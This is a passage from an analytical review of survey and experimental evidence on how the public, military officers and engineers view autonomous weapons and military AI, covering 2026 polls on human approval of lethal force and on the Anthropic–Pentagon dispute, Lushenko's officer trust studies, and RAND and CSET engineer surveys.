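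Accountability mattered less than ethicists might expect. Telling people that officers would answer for unlawful deaths did not make them noticeably more willing to use the autonomous drone. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 57 percent said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by the autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than the others to choose it. The researchers also found limited evidence that people who worried about human dignity were more opposed.

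This seems to conflict with a 2020 survey by the polling firm Ipsos, which *Algorithmic Aversion?* also describes. In that survey, 66 percent of the opponents of autonomous weapons agreed that letting machines decide to kill would "cross a moral line", and 53 percent agreed that the weapons would be unaccountable. The difference may come from the questions. People readily agree with a moral objection when a pollster offers it, but someone choosing between two drones for a particular strike thinks first about which one is more likely to hit the wrong house. Carpenter's respondents did raise morality without prompting, but she had asked them about the weapons in general.

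The experiment has two weaknesses. Respondents had to pick one of the drones and could not call off the strike, so they could choose the autonomous drone without approving of it. They were also given the error rates as facts. In practice, these rates would come from a military or a manufacturer with an interest in the result, and people might not believe them. If voters do believe them, whoever tests the weapon and publishes its error rate has great influence over public support.

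The result also appears outside the United States. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarizes a later experiment by Rosendorf, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target changed opinion in a similar way in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

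A moral objection can also be about a weapon's effects. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) sorts attitudes by whether a person holds them as a moral conviction and whether they concern the nature of the weapon or its effects. One person may think it wrong for any machine to decide to kill, however accurate it is. Another may feel just as strongly that it is wrong to endanger civilians, but would change her mind about a weapon that endangered fewer of them. Its two national surveys found that moral conviction was common, but that opponents had varied reasons and some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. A single figure for "opposition" therefore doesn't show how many opponents better engineering could win over.

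Americans are also more willing to support autonomous weapons if other countries develop them first. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports on a 2025 survey by the polling firm Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in AI. In the survey, 39 percent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it. When asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53 percent were in favor and 32 percent against. The share without an opinion hardly changed, so the shift came mainly from opponents changing sides.

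Many Americans may believe that this condition will soon hold. In the same survey, 87 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within twenty years. If people in rival countries reason the same way, each public could oppose these weapons and still support its own government's program. An international agreement might then suit all of them better than an arms race. However, Gallup's question was about developing the weapons, and people may hold their use to a higher standard.

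### Who should approve a strike

Several American pollsters asked about military AI in February and March 2026, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were disputing the company's refusal to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Their questions were closer to actual policy than the earlier ones.

The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults on February 25 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reported that 79 percent wanted a human to always make the final decision before lethal force is used, including 81 percent of Democrats and 81 percent of Republicans. Three-quarters said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. The phrase "not yet" is consistent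 with the change of opinion that Rosendorf and colleagues observed.

Most people would still let the military study autonomous weapons. In the ITIF poll, 49 percent wanted the United States to research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, 21 percent wanted it to research and deploy them, and 13 percent opposed even the research. A policy of research without deployment may be hard to maintain, because a country that has finished the research can deploy the weapons quickly, and would have a strong reason to do so if a rival deployed its own.

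In early March, Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 adults for a different sponsor, Americans for Responsible Innovation. *National Tracking Poll* (2026) gives the exact wording of the questions, so readers can see how much the phrasing affected the answers.

| Question, in brief | In favor | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal decisions should involve "meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI | 75% | 11% | 14% |
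| A human operator must approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can kill | 72% | 13% | 15% |
| AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on their own" to take a life in war | 29% | 57% | 14% |

Only 13 percent opposed requiring human approval, but 29 percent thought that AI weapons should sometimes be allowed to decide alone. Confusion may explain some of the difference, because the poll offered degrees of agreement as answers to a yes-or-no question about deciding alone. Some people may also want human approval as a general rule, with exceptions. Either way, the share of Americans who firmly reject autonomous killing is probably closer to 57 percent than to the three-quarters in the headlines.

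Those headlines suited the poll's sponsor, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Its announcement, *New Poll* (Rocco, 2026), led with the 75 percent, and its president had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. This doesn't make the poll wrong, and ITIF's results are similar. But few people will defend leaving lethal decisions "entirely" to a machine.

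Both polls covered human approval only in general terms, not whether two seconds per target counts as approval or whether a crew defending a ship from missiles needs to give it.

The public also agrees much less about decision-support systems. Quinnipiac telephoned a random sample of 1,397 adults in March 2026 and found that 51 percent opposed the military's using AI "to select military targets", while 36 percent supported it. Adults born after 1996 opposed it by 69 to 24 percent, but the oldest generation favored it by 47 to 32. Yet Americans in the nine-country survey had given AI that identifies targets for air strikes an average of 4.85 out of 7. "Select" sounds more final than "identify", and Quinnipiac called people after weeks of news about AI and the war in Iran. A random telephone sample may also reach people who avoid online panels, and they may like AI less. The public's view of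 the software that militaries already use therefore remains unclear. This is a serious gap because such software may influence far more strikes than fully autonomous weapons do.

### Who should set the limits

Americans of both parties want a human to make the final decision, but they are sharply divided over who should be able to insist on it. Pollsters have worded this choice in different ways.

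ITIF described a trade-off between letting AI companies restrict how customers use their technology, including for autonomous weapons, and requiring them to give the military full access. YouGov (2026), polling for *The Economist*, asked whether companies should be able to restrict military use of their tools or whether the military should be able to use them however it wants. *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a survey of 1,541 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, also offered a compromise between the company and the military. It named no outside sponsor. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked what the government should do if a company refused.

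| 2026 poll | For the company's limits | For the military's access | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, adults | 53% | 29% | 18% chose neither |
| YouGov, adults | 44% | 25% | 31% chose neither |
| Change Research, registered voters | 42% | 17% | 23% compromise, 18% something else or unsure |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, adults | 41% negotiate limits or safeguards | 12% require access, 16% ban the company from doing business | 31% not sure |

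Companies led in every poll that offered a direct choice, but they had a majority only in the ITIF poll, which mentioned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons as examples of what a company might forbid. Demand Progress (2026), an advocacy group, got a similar result when it asked 1,251 likely voters whether the government should be able to make AI companies provide unrestricted access. Fifty-three percent said no when the access was for military operations, and 66 percent said no when it was for analyzing Americans' personal data. Some of the support for company limits may therefore come from fear of surveillance at home rather than from views about weapons.

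People can support a company's right to refuse without trusting it to make the rules. When ITIF asked whom people trusted most on AI decisions, only 14 percent chose AI companies, and the same share chose the military. An independent scientific or ethics board was the most common choice, at 22 percent, while 25 percent weren't sure. Many Americans seem to want companies to be able to refuse because they don't trust the government to decide alone. That distrust is a reason to have more than one check on the military, but it does little to justify letting engineers or their employers make the rules.

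The party split raises more doubt about these numbers. In the YouGov poll, Democrats favored the companies by 64 to 10 percent, and Republicans favored the military by 47 to 24. Change Research then described the actual dispute, naming Anthropic and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Overall, 47 percent of voters sided with Anthropic, 31 percent with Hegseth, and 21 percent were not sure. Democrats backed Anthropic by 78 to 4, and Republicans backed Hegseth by 62 to 14. The result might well be different with a Democratic president and a company that conservatives admired. According to ITIF, 56 percent of adults had heard little or nothing about the dispute in late February, so many were probably reacting to the names.

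Only Change Research reported how people with a personal tie to the armed forces answered. Voters from military families sided with Anthropic by 44 to 35 percent, with 19 percent not sure. That lead is narrower than the one among all voters, but it hardly suggests that military families want companies to drop their conditions. A military family can include a serving officer's parents as well as the officer, so the figure is weak evidence about service members. Americans for Responsible Innovation counted 306 respondents from military households, about 14 percent of its sample, but its published results don't show how they answered.

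### Whether leaders listen

Polls affect weapons only if officials act on them. Jungherr and colleagues did not study whether officials do, and they leave that question to future research. The closest evidence comes from experiments on the use of force in general.

The political scientists Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia ran an experiment in which they told some British members of Parliament what the public thought about a military question. This moved the members' own preferences toward the public's view. Erik Lin-Greenberg ran a related experiment with American military officers, who were less willing to recommend using force when they learned that the public opposed it.

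When elected politicians respond to public opinion, democracy is working roughly as it should. It is less clear that officers should do the same. On the principal-agent account, the military answers to elected civilians, whose job is to judge what voters will accept. If a general quietly drops an option because it polls badly, the president may never learn that it was militarily sound.

Both experiments concerned decisions that voters would notice. A strike threshold is much harder to notice, and a politician has little to fear from voters who don't know it exists. Leaders in the experiments also received one clear message about public opinion, whereas officials deciding on military AI can cite public support for keeping a human in the loop (79 percent want a human to make the final decision) or for autonomous weapons (53 percent would build them if rivals did).

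Leaders also influence public opinion. Horowitz argues that people form their views of unfamiliar weapons from what leaders tell them, and the party split over Anthropic fits that argument. A defense secretary could announce that a rival has built autonomous weapons, commission a poll, and find majority support that the announcement helped create.

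## What service members and defense officials accept and reject

Researchers know much less about opinion inside the armed forces than about public opinion. Carpenter reported that military respondents opposed autonomous weapons more than civilians did, but most of those respondents were probably veterans and relatives of service members. Later researchers have questioned service members directly, but most had to rely on whichever officers, cadets and soldiers they could reach.

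### What makes officers trust a system

The most detailed American evidence comes from Paul Lushenko, a professor at the U.S. Army War College. In October 2023 he surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College. The military will draw its future generals and admirals from the students at these two schools. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports the results of a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge profiles whose features vary at random so that the researcher can estimate each feature's effect.

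Each officer read about a large war in which the U.S. Army uses a new AI technology against an enemy of similar strength. Nine features of the technology varied:

- the platform (ground, air or space)
- the purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- its precision
- its autonomy
- the number of civilians killed
- the number of American soldiers saved
- its contribution to the mission
- who regulated it
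- which other country had adopted it

Each officer rated nine such profiles on a trust scale from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, which produced more than 800 ratings (Lushenko, 2024, *Trust but verify*).

Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

| Feature | Compared with | Change in average trust |
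|---|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy | Some human control | −0.09 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection | Strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

The highest civilian death toll lowered trust by more than a step, while full autonomy lowered it by about a third of a step. Part of this difference comes from the ranges Lushenko chose, since two deaths to hundreds or more is a bigger change than moderate to maximum precision. But the officers lost trust in any system that killed more than about 20 civilians, however much it contributed to the mission. Like the Americans who chose between two drones in the Boko Haram experiment, the officers cared a great deal about who would be hit.

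Some officers' explanations of their ratings imply a threshold for strikes. One wanted precision above 95 percent from any strike system "without a human to hold accountable". If this officer meant that a drone should hold fire whenever it is less than 95 percent sure, they consider a wrongful strike 19 times as bad as a missed threat. Another officer would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers, although the law of armed conflict sets no ratio between the two.

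The officers trusted systems that shared control between a person and a machine (0.68) more than either fully autonomous systems (0.59) or manually operated ones. Lushenko stresses their skepticism of full autonomy, yet 0.59 corresponds to about 3.4 on the original scale, slightly above the middle. That average includes many systems that don't carry out strikes. The combination of full autonomy and use in strikes lowered trust by 0.12.

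Lushenko also emphasizes the officers' preference for international regulation, but they trusted systems under American regulation almost as much (0.66 against 0.67), and the difference could easily be chance. Whether a system was regulated seems to have mattered more than who regulated it. Officers who thought Congress should approve military uses of AI were also more trusting, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. Lushenko did not vary congressional approval at random, so he can't tell whether it would cause trust. He suggests that approval might protect commanders from blame when something goes wrong.

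The study is also limited by its convenience sample of 100 people. Each person gave nine ratings, which makes the estimates more precise but doesn't make the sample typical of the officer corps. Some profiles were also odd, such as a communications relay that kills civilians. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions in the "war room", but the scenario described an army using new technology in a war. In 2024 he described the same survey as being about trust in AI on the battlefield, which seems closer to what the officers read.

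### Supporting a system without trusting it

Lushenko defines trust as the belief that a system will reliably perform as expected. Support means approving of its adoption. The two often go together, but an officer can want her army to have a weapon she doesn't expect to work reliably.

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports a separate experiment at the same two colleges that measured both. Lushenko randomly assigned officers to five groups. Four groups read about AI that made either tactical decisions (on the battlefield) or strategic ones (about the overall conduct of a war), overseen by either a human or a machine. The fifth, a baseline group, read a version without these details.

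Compared with the baseline group, officers trusted strategic AI 18.8 percent less under machine oversight and 10.5 percent less under human oversight. Their support for strategic AI under machine oversight fell by about as much as their trust did. But they supported tactical AI under machine oversight significantly more than they trusted it, and they supported it more than any of the other three types. Lushenko calls this type "minotaur warfare" because the machine is the head and the soldiers are the body.

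Lushenko concludes that officers consistently prefer human control. Their answers about trust fit that conclusion, but their support for minotaur warfare, which has the less human form of oversight, does not.

Lushenko suggests that officers feel obliged to accept this kind of warfare because the Army and Navy are building their plans around it. Another possible explanation is that officers expect a machine-run drone swarm to make serious mistakes but still want one, because they think an enemy with a faster swarm would destroy their units first. Lushenko calls the mismatch between trust and support a serious problem. The mismatch is dangerous when officers keep their doubts to themselves, but it can also lead them to demand more testing, which is useful.

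The distinction also helps explain how officers respond to foreign competition. Americans in the Gallup survey were much more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries had done so first. In the conjoint experiment, officers' trust hardly depended on whether China, Russia or a friendly country had adopted the technology. A rival's adoption is a reason to want a weapon but not much evidence that it works. One officer saw it as a reason for doubt, because China might also have developed countermeasures. In the five-group experiment, however, officers who thought foreign adoption forced the United States to follow tended to trust AI more, so wanting a weapon and trusting it are not entirely separate.

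Finnish officers also cite a rival's use of AI as a reason to support it. For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers on Finland's general staff course between 2023 and 2025. These were 69 percent of the officers invited, which makes the sample more representative of its target group than those of most military surveys. The officers strongly supported AI for demanding military tasks as long as people stayed involved in decisions. Two of their main reasons were that Finland has to keep up with technology and that neighboring Russia uses these capabilities.

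The Finnish officers' answers changed over time. When asked whether the military should limit AI to routine data collection and monitoring, some officers defended limits by saying the technology was immature. By autumn 2025, most answers favored using AI as widely as possible, arguing that limits would only give the enemy an advantage. Different officers take the course each year, so the change doesn't show that individuals changed their minds. Respondents also had to assume that the law allowed each use and that other NATO members had approved a similar solution, which removed two possible reasons to say no.

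Turunen and Keinonen summarize the officers' condition as having a human on the loop. But many of the officers wrote that a human should have the last word, especially over lethal force, which sounds more like a human in the loop. So it isn't clear whether the officers would accept a drone that attacks unless someone stops it.

### Differences by rank, service and job

Senior officers seem to demand more of AI than future officers do. In November 2023 Lushenko gave his conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares American university students to become officers. He reports that the cadets trusted AI more than the officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed the most to the mission.

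That combination is worrying because a less accurate system misidentifies more targets. Even so, Lushenko says that *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), his study with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, matches his officer survey in finding that service members don't want to hand decisions over to machines entirely.

Two surveys a month apart can't show why the cadets differed. If the difference is generational, the officer corps will become more tolerant of error as the cadets rise through it. If years of service make people more careful, the cadets may end up thinking like today's colonels.

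Australian cadets were less willing to deploy with robots that had more control over the use of force. Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019 about joining a combat mission in a team with robots at four levels of autonomy.

When a human operator controlled every function of the robot, 3.3 percent of trainees were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy. That rose to 6 percent when the robot could carry out some preprogrammed functions by itself. When it could make preprogrammed decisions about using force in defined areas, 51.7 percent were willing or somewhat willing. Galliott and Wyatt write that a majority would not deploy at the highest level of autonomy, which fits common definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon. Their figures for each service suggest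 a share slightly below half. In the Navy, 41.9 percent of trainees were unwilling or somewhat unwilling, compared with 48.2 percent in the Army and 50 percent in the Air Force, which comes to about 47 percent when weighted by the size of each group.

The differences between services are hard to explain, since the trainees had done most of their training together. Galliott and Wyatt think service culture can't be the whole reason. Their question was also more personal than the usual poll question about support. A trainee might refuse to serve beside an autonomous weapon because it could shoot her by mistake, but still be content for someone else to use it far away.

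Between 83 and 89 percent of the trainees rated reducing harm to Australian forces, allies and civilians as an important benefit, but fewer than 12 percent said the same about reducing harm to enemy combatants. Galliott and Wyatt took this as a warning sign and recommended more ethics training. The low figure isn't shocking, because soldiers may lawfully attack enemy combatants, but it could still affect a weapon's design. The ability to recognize a surrender mainly protects the enemy, and officers who give little weight to protecting the enemy may not think to require it.

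Soldiers who had just finished field exercises raised more practical concerns. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collected the views of more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, for the U.S. Army's Armaments Center, which develops weapons. Their opinions on lethal autonomous weapons ranged from never using them to letting AI identify, target and attack. They were generally more comfortable with AI for detection and surveillance. They worried about batteries, weather, lost connections and malfunctions, as they would with any other equipment, and they wanted an emergency stop to prevent attacks on civilians or their own side.

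The soldiers gave some of the few available numbers on how accurate and confident an AI should be. In written answers, they wanted the system to tell friend from foe with at least 90 percent accuracy, and some demanded 100 percent for friendly forces and civilians. But in a questionnaire on how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its output, their average answer was between 70 and 80 percent.

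Those lower figures probably aren't strike thresholds. The questions covered several phases of an attack, and a soldier may reasonably need less certainty to keep watching a vehicle than to destroy it. The targets included vehicles and four-legged robots as well as people. If the figures were strike thresholds, they would imply that soldiers consider a wrongful strike only about 2.3 to 4 times as bad as a missed threat. Only 22 soldiers answered this questionnaire, and Mezzacappa and colleagues warn against relying on the numbers.

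The researchers collected little information about who the soldiers were, and their summary doesn't compare officers with enlisted soldiers, though it notes that decision-makers in particular asked for direct experience with a weapon in varied and difficult conditions. So the evidence on rank comes mainly from comparing senior officers with people who are not yet officers, and it reveals very little about enlisted operators.

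A service member's job may shape their views as much as rank does. Lushenko describes a 2017 study by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, which found that service members who coordinate air strikes for ground troops preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to remotely piloted drones when those troops were under fire. Some drone operators disputed the findings. Each group may trust the part of the system it knows best, which would be a reason not to let any one branch speak for the whole military.

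### Red lines among national security practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed a broader group between April and July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 people with national security experience, including military officers and civilian officials, past and present, and specialists from universities and technical fields. The Future of Life Institute funded the survey and was a partner in it. That institute has organized a call to prohibit superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely.

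The survey asked which red lines the respondents would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm.

| Proposed red line | Share in favor |
|---|---|
| Humans, not AI, must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| No autonomous AI control of nuclear command, control and communications | 89% |
| No AI-initiated military action that could trigger escalation between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
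| No autonomous escalation of an operation | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorization | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Agreement was weaker, at 56 percent, on lethal autonomy, the red line closest to the public debate about "killer robots". The item's wording may partly explain this. A respondent could object to a drone that chooses which trucks to strike but not select this item because she doesn't expect one drone to start a wider war. Others may want to keep the option for tasks such as missile defense. The remaining 44 percent therefore don't necessarily approve of machines that kill without authorization.

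This group seems to worry about speed at least as much as autonomy itself. When asked to rank the risks of military AI, 62 percent put decisions that move too fast for human commanders among their top three, and it ranked highest overall. A rule requiring human approval would do little by itself to reduce that risk.

Only 2 percent of the respondents saw no significant opportunities in AI for the armed forces, and many hoped it would improve cyber defense and intelligence analysis. But 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, while 10 percent were opposed.

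These results provide little information about the officer corps. The published findings don't separate officers from civilians, and 47 percent of the respondents with government experience had worked at the Department of Defense, which also employs many civilians. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. They acknowledge that people who already worry about AI may have been more likely to take part, and they describe the sample as unrepresentative.

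### How these views reach the weapon

Officers can write their preferences into a weapon's requirements. Lushenko points out that senior officers may have to adopt AI if political leaders order it, but still have latitude over how the military develops it, trains people to use it and brings it into units. A preference that looks modest in a survey can have large effects when it becomes a requirement. If officers require the truck-hunting drone from the earlier example to obey an emergency stop at any moment, as the soldiers wanted, the drone needs a radio link that survives jamming, and someone has to decide what it does if the link fails. If it must hold fire, the army has given up one of the main reasons for making the drone autonomous.

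Soldiers' views can also reach engineers more directly. Mezzacappa and colleagues surveyed soldiers specifically to guide the people who design autonomous weapons. Engineers then hear from people who may have to rely on the weapon in combat, but they don't learn what elected officials would want. A preference held by a few dozen soldiers could become part of the design without any civilian official having considered it.

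Officers can also insist on their standards during testing. The soldiers asked for evidence of past successes and failures, reports from others who had used the weapon, and tests in difficult conditions by people with no stake in the outcome. Respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey doubted that the government could provide such tests, because it lacks the independent capacity to evaluate AI and depends on its suppliers for expertise. An officer may therefore be unable to check whether a weapon meets their standards. Senior officials check weapons separately in a formal review.

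Commanders can also change how much control people have without changing the software. If a drone can attack on its own, a cautious commander could use rules of engagement to require approval for every attack, while a more trusting one could let it attack freely within a certain area, if higher orders allowed. Mezzacappa and colleagues began to study this by asking ten soldiers how confident an AI should be under "weapons tight" rules, which generally allow fire only at identified enemies, and under the looser "weapons free" rules. Ten people are too few to settle anything, but the design allows for the same soldier wanting different thresholds under different orders.

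The gap between trust and support matters when officers advise civilian leaders. A general may honestly tell a senator that he supports a new drone even if he wouldn't rely on it near his own troops. The senator would learn more by also asking under what conditions he expects it to fail. On the principal-agent account, the military's knowledge of such failures is one of its main advantages over the civilians who are supposed to monitor it. Lushenko notes that military leaders set the norms that influence whether subordinates adopt AI, so junior officers may also hide their doubts from a commander who is known to be enthusiastic about it.

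Operators in the field can undo much of what others decided. Lushenko warns that service members who distrust a system may intervene so often that it loses its benefits, and that distrust can slow the approval of targets. This distrust is sometimes good judgment, as when an operator has noticed that the software mistakes ambulances for army trucks. In other cases, operators are in effect substituting their own policy for one that civilians chose. Reviewers couldn't tell which had happened from a record of rejected targets unless they also examined the targets.

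Too much trust may be harder to notice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that this bias could lead to accidents and unintended escalation. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the U.S. Army War College, describes an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people pay closer attention to systems that fail often.

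Suppose software identifies targets correctly 99 times in 100, and its errors are independent of one another. An operator who reviews 50 targets in a shift has about a 60 percent chance of seeing no mistakes (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). After several shifts without a mistake, she may start approving targets without really looking, and so miss an error. If the software were right only 80 percent of the time, she would almost certainly see mistakes in the first 50 targets.

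Training may help service members judge when to rely on AI. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested West Point cadets for both automation bias and its opposite, an unwillingness to use good algorithmic advice. Defense One reported in *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that cadets can learn to be more appropriately skeptical of AI. Such a test can't reproduce the exhaustion and fear of battle, when an operator may be most tempted to accept whatever the AI recommends.

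## What engineers accept and reject

Most of what researchers know about engineers' views of military AI comes from three surveys that ran between autumn 2019 and spring 2021. The surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the release of ChatGPT and the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so engineers may think differently today.

No comparable survey of engineers from 2025 or 2026 has turned up. The nearest is the 2026 survey of national security professionals by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, which included some technical experts.

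### RAND's survey of software engineers

The largest of the three surveys began because the Pentagon worried that it was losing access to the best software talent. In 2018, Google employees had pushed their company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze video footage. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*, a request for permission to run the survey, commentators on the supposed divide between engineers and the military had relied mainly on preconceptions or anecdotes about individual engineers. Two Pentagon offices hired RAND, a nonprofit research institute, to get better evidence, at an estimated cost of $650,000.

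RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* surveyed software engineers and other technical staff. Edwards (2022), in *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*, reported that 1,178 people responded between December 2020 and April 2021. They belonged to three groups: employees of large Silicon Valley companies, employees of defense contractors, and alumni of universities with leading computer science departments.

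RAND described various ways the military might use AI and asked how comfortable respondents were with each. The scenarios differed in their distance from the battlefield, their destructiveness and the degree of human supervision, according to *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*, a reprint of RAND's summary by the Argentine defense university UNDEF. The summary does not list accuracy among these factors, although error rates strongly influenced the public in the drone experiment and civilian deaths strongly influenced American officers. This omission is unfortunate because engineers probably know more than either group about how often such software is wrong.

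CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, later compared RAND's results with those of its own survey. RAND's respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with several protective and non-battlefield uses, including auditing financial transactions, helping in natural disasters, planning battlefield supplies and using force to intercept unmanned weapons. So these engineers didn't object to every use of force by AI, and many might accept a system that shoots down drones even if they would reject one that attacks people.

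Respondents were far less comfortable with lethal uses of AI. Seventy-one percent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. Respondents also had significant concerns about decision-support systems that recommend lethal force, so keeping a human in the loop evidently did not fully reassure them.

About a third of respondents from the three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, compared with 71 percent for unsupervised lethal force. The first figure is probably lower because it also reflects lethal uses that a person supervises.

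The discomfort doesn't seem to come from pacifism or indifference to foreign threats. More than three-quarters of each group saw China and Russia as serious threats to the United States, and more than two-thirds of each considered cyberattacks a critical threat. Nearly 90 percent of all respondents thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against aggression.

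The groups differed much more in military experience. Fewer than 2 percent of the Silicon Valley respondents had served, compared with almost 20 percent of the software engineers at defense contractors. At those rates, a random team of ten would have about an 82 percent chance of including no veterans in Silicon Valley (0.98^10) and about an 11 percent chance at a contractor (0.80^10). A Silicon Valley engineer deciding whether a pickup with six men in the back should count as military may have no veteran nearby to ask.

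UNDEF reports that technology workers trusted the chief executives of technology companies almost as little as they trusted elected officials or the heads of federal agencies. An engineer who doesn't want the Pentagon to set the limits on a weapon may not want her company's chief executive to set them either.

The main weakness of the survey is its response rate of 1.1 percent, which implies that RAND invited roughly 100,000 people. The Pentagon had planned for 4,000 responses. If engineers who were uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force were twice as likely to respond as the others, their true share among those invited would be about 55 percent instead of 71. If they were about two and a half times as likely, they would no longer be a majority. If they were half as likely, their share would be about 83 percent. So a majority of those invited were probably uncomfortable, but the exact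 share is uncertain.

A companion study, *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley* (Voss and Ryseff, 2022), compared the language of official documents from the Pentagon and Silicon Valley companies. The two were furthest apart on sense of duty and also far apart on hierarchy. They were closest on what management researchers call "clan" culture, in which an organization resembles an extended family, and fairly close on flexibility and innovation.

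Official documents are better evidence of the culture leaders want than of what employees believe. Still, a real difference in hierarchy would help explain why officers and engineers can see the same act so differently. Officers learn to object in private and then carry out a lawful order, whereas an engineer may see an open letter to the chief executive as a normal way to disagree.

### Whether engineers would do the work

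Someone can be comfortable with a weapon and still not want to build it. In *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) asked 160 AI professionals about working on projects the Pentagon funds. The title quotes one answer about the best reason to do such work and one about the best reason to refuse it. The researchers found respondents through LinkedIn at AI companies in six American metropolitan areas and surveyed them for CSET between March and May 2020.

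Thirty-eight percent of AI experts felt positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, nearly 40 percent were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative. Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020) reported that most were positive or neutral. Most were also neutral or negative, so the neutral group can be counted as evidence of either openness or reluctance.

The survey also included an experiment in which each respondent read about one of several contracts their employer might bid for. Some contracts were for predicting extreme weather to help with disaster relief, others were for augmented reality headsets to make soldiers more effective in battle, and one was for office administration. When the project served the United States alone, 86 percent were willing to work on the weather forecasts and 42 percent on the headsets.

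Those percentages represent about 18 of 21 people and 8 of 19, so neither is precise. The difference in average willingness between humanitarian and battlefield work was statistically significant. But the survey did not ask directly whether people would work on autonomous weapons. Someone who would build the headset, which leaves the shooting to the soldier, might refuse to build a drone that chooses its own targets.

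In response to an open question about the most convincing reason to work on such a project, about 65 percent of respondents mentioned doing good, most often for their country, and 59 percent mentioned harm when asked for the best reason not to. About 40 percent said they would be more willing if the application was defensive.

A greater foreign threat would have persuaded few of those who objected. Among respondents who already felt positive about Pentagon work, 40 percent said that increased threats from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to do it. Only 9 percent of those who felt negative said the same, about 3 people out of 33. In the Gallup survey, many Americans who opposed developing autonomous weapons switched to supporting it when asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first. The questions differ too much to prove that engineers are harder to persuade,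 but the Pentagon shouldn't assume that warnings about China would persuade those who refuse its projects.

The Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, shortly before the survey, but 67 percent of respondents were not at all familiar with them. When asked whether the principles changed their willingness to work on Pentagon projects, over half said no, and nearly all the others said they had become more willing.

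Engineers who object to military work may not know when they are doing it. Only 17 percent of respondents said they always knew who was funding their projects, and 31 percent, including that group, said they knew more than half the time. An engineer who refuses to build weapons could still improve an image classifier that is later used in one.

Sixty-two people answered a question about who should be responsible for limiting the harmful effects of new AI technologies. Nearly all named national governments, and they tended to rank governments first. Ninety-one percent also named companies. Respondents ranked individual researchers last. Engineers with these views might want the right to refuse a project, but they were hardly asking for the final say over military AI.

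Like RAND, CSET struggled to get responses. Aiken and colleagues report a response rate of 4 percent, while CSET's later comparison reports 164 responses and a rate of 1.4 percent. Removing references to national security from the invitation did not noticeably change the response rate. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that AI professionals ignore surveys in general rather than this subject in particular.

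CSET overstates the difference between its survey and RAND's when it argues that its own assessed behavior and RAND's assessed attitudes. CSET's respondents only said whether they would accept a project, and they might act differently if offered one. For example, an employee with a mortgage may join a project she told a researcher she would avoid.

### Machine learning researchers and autonomous weapons

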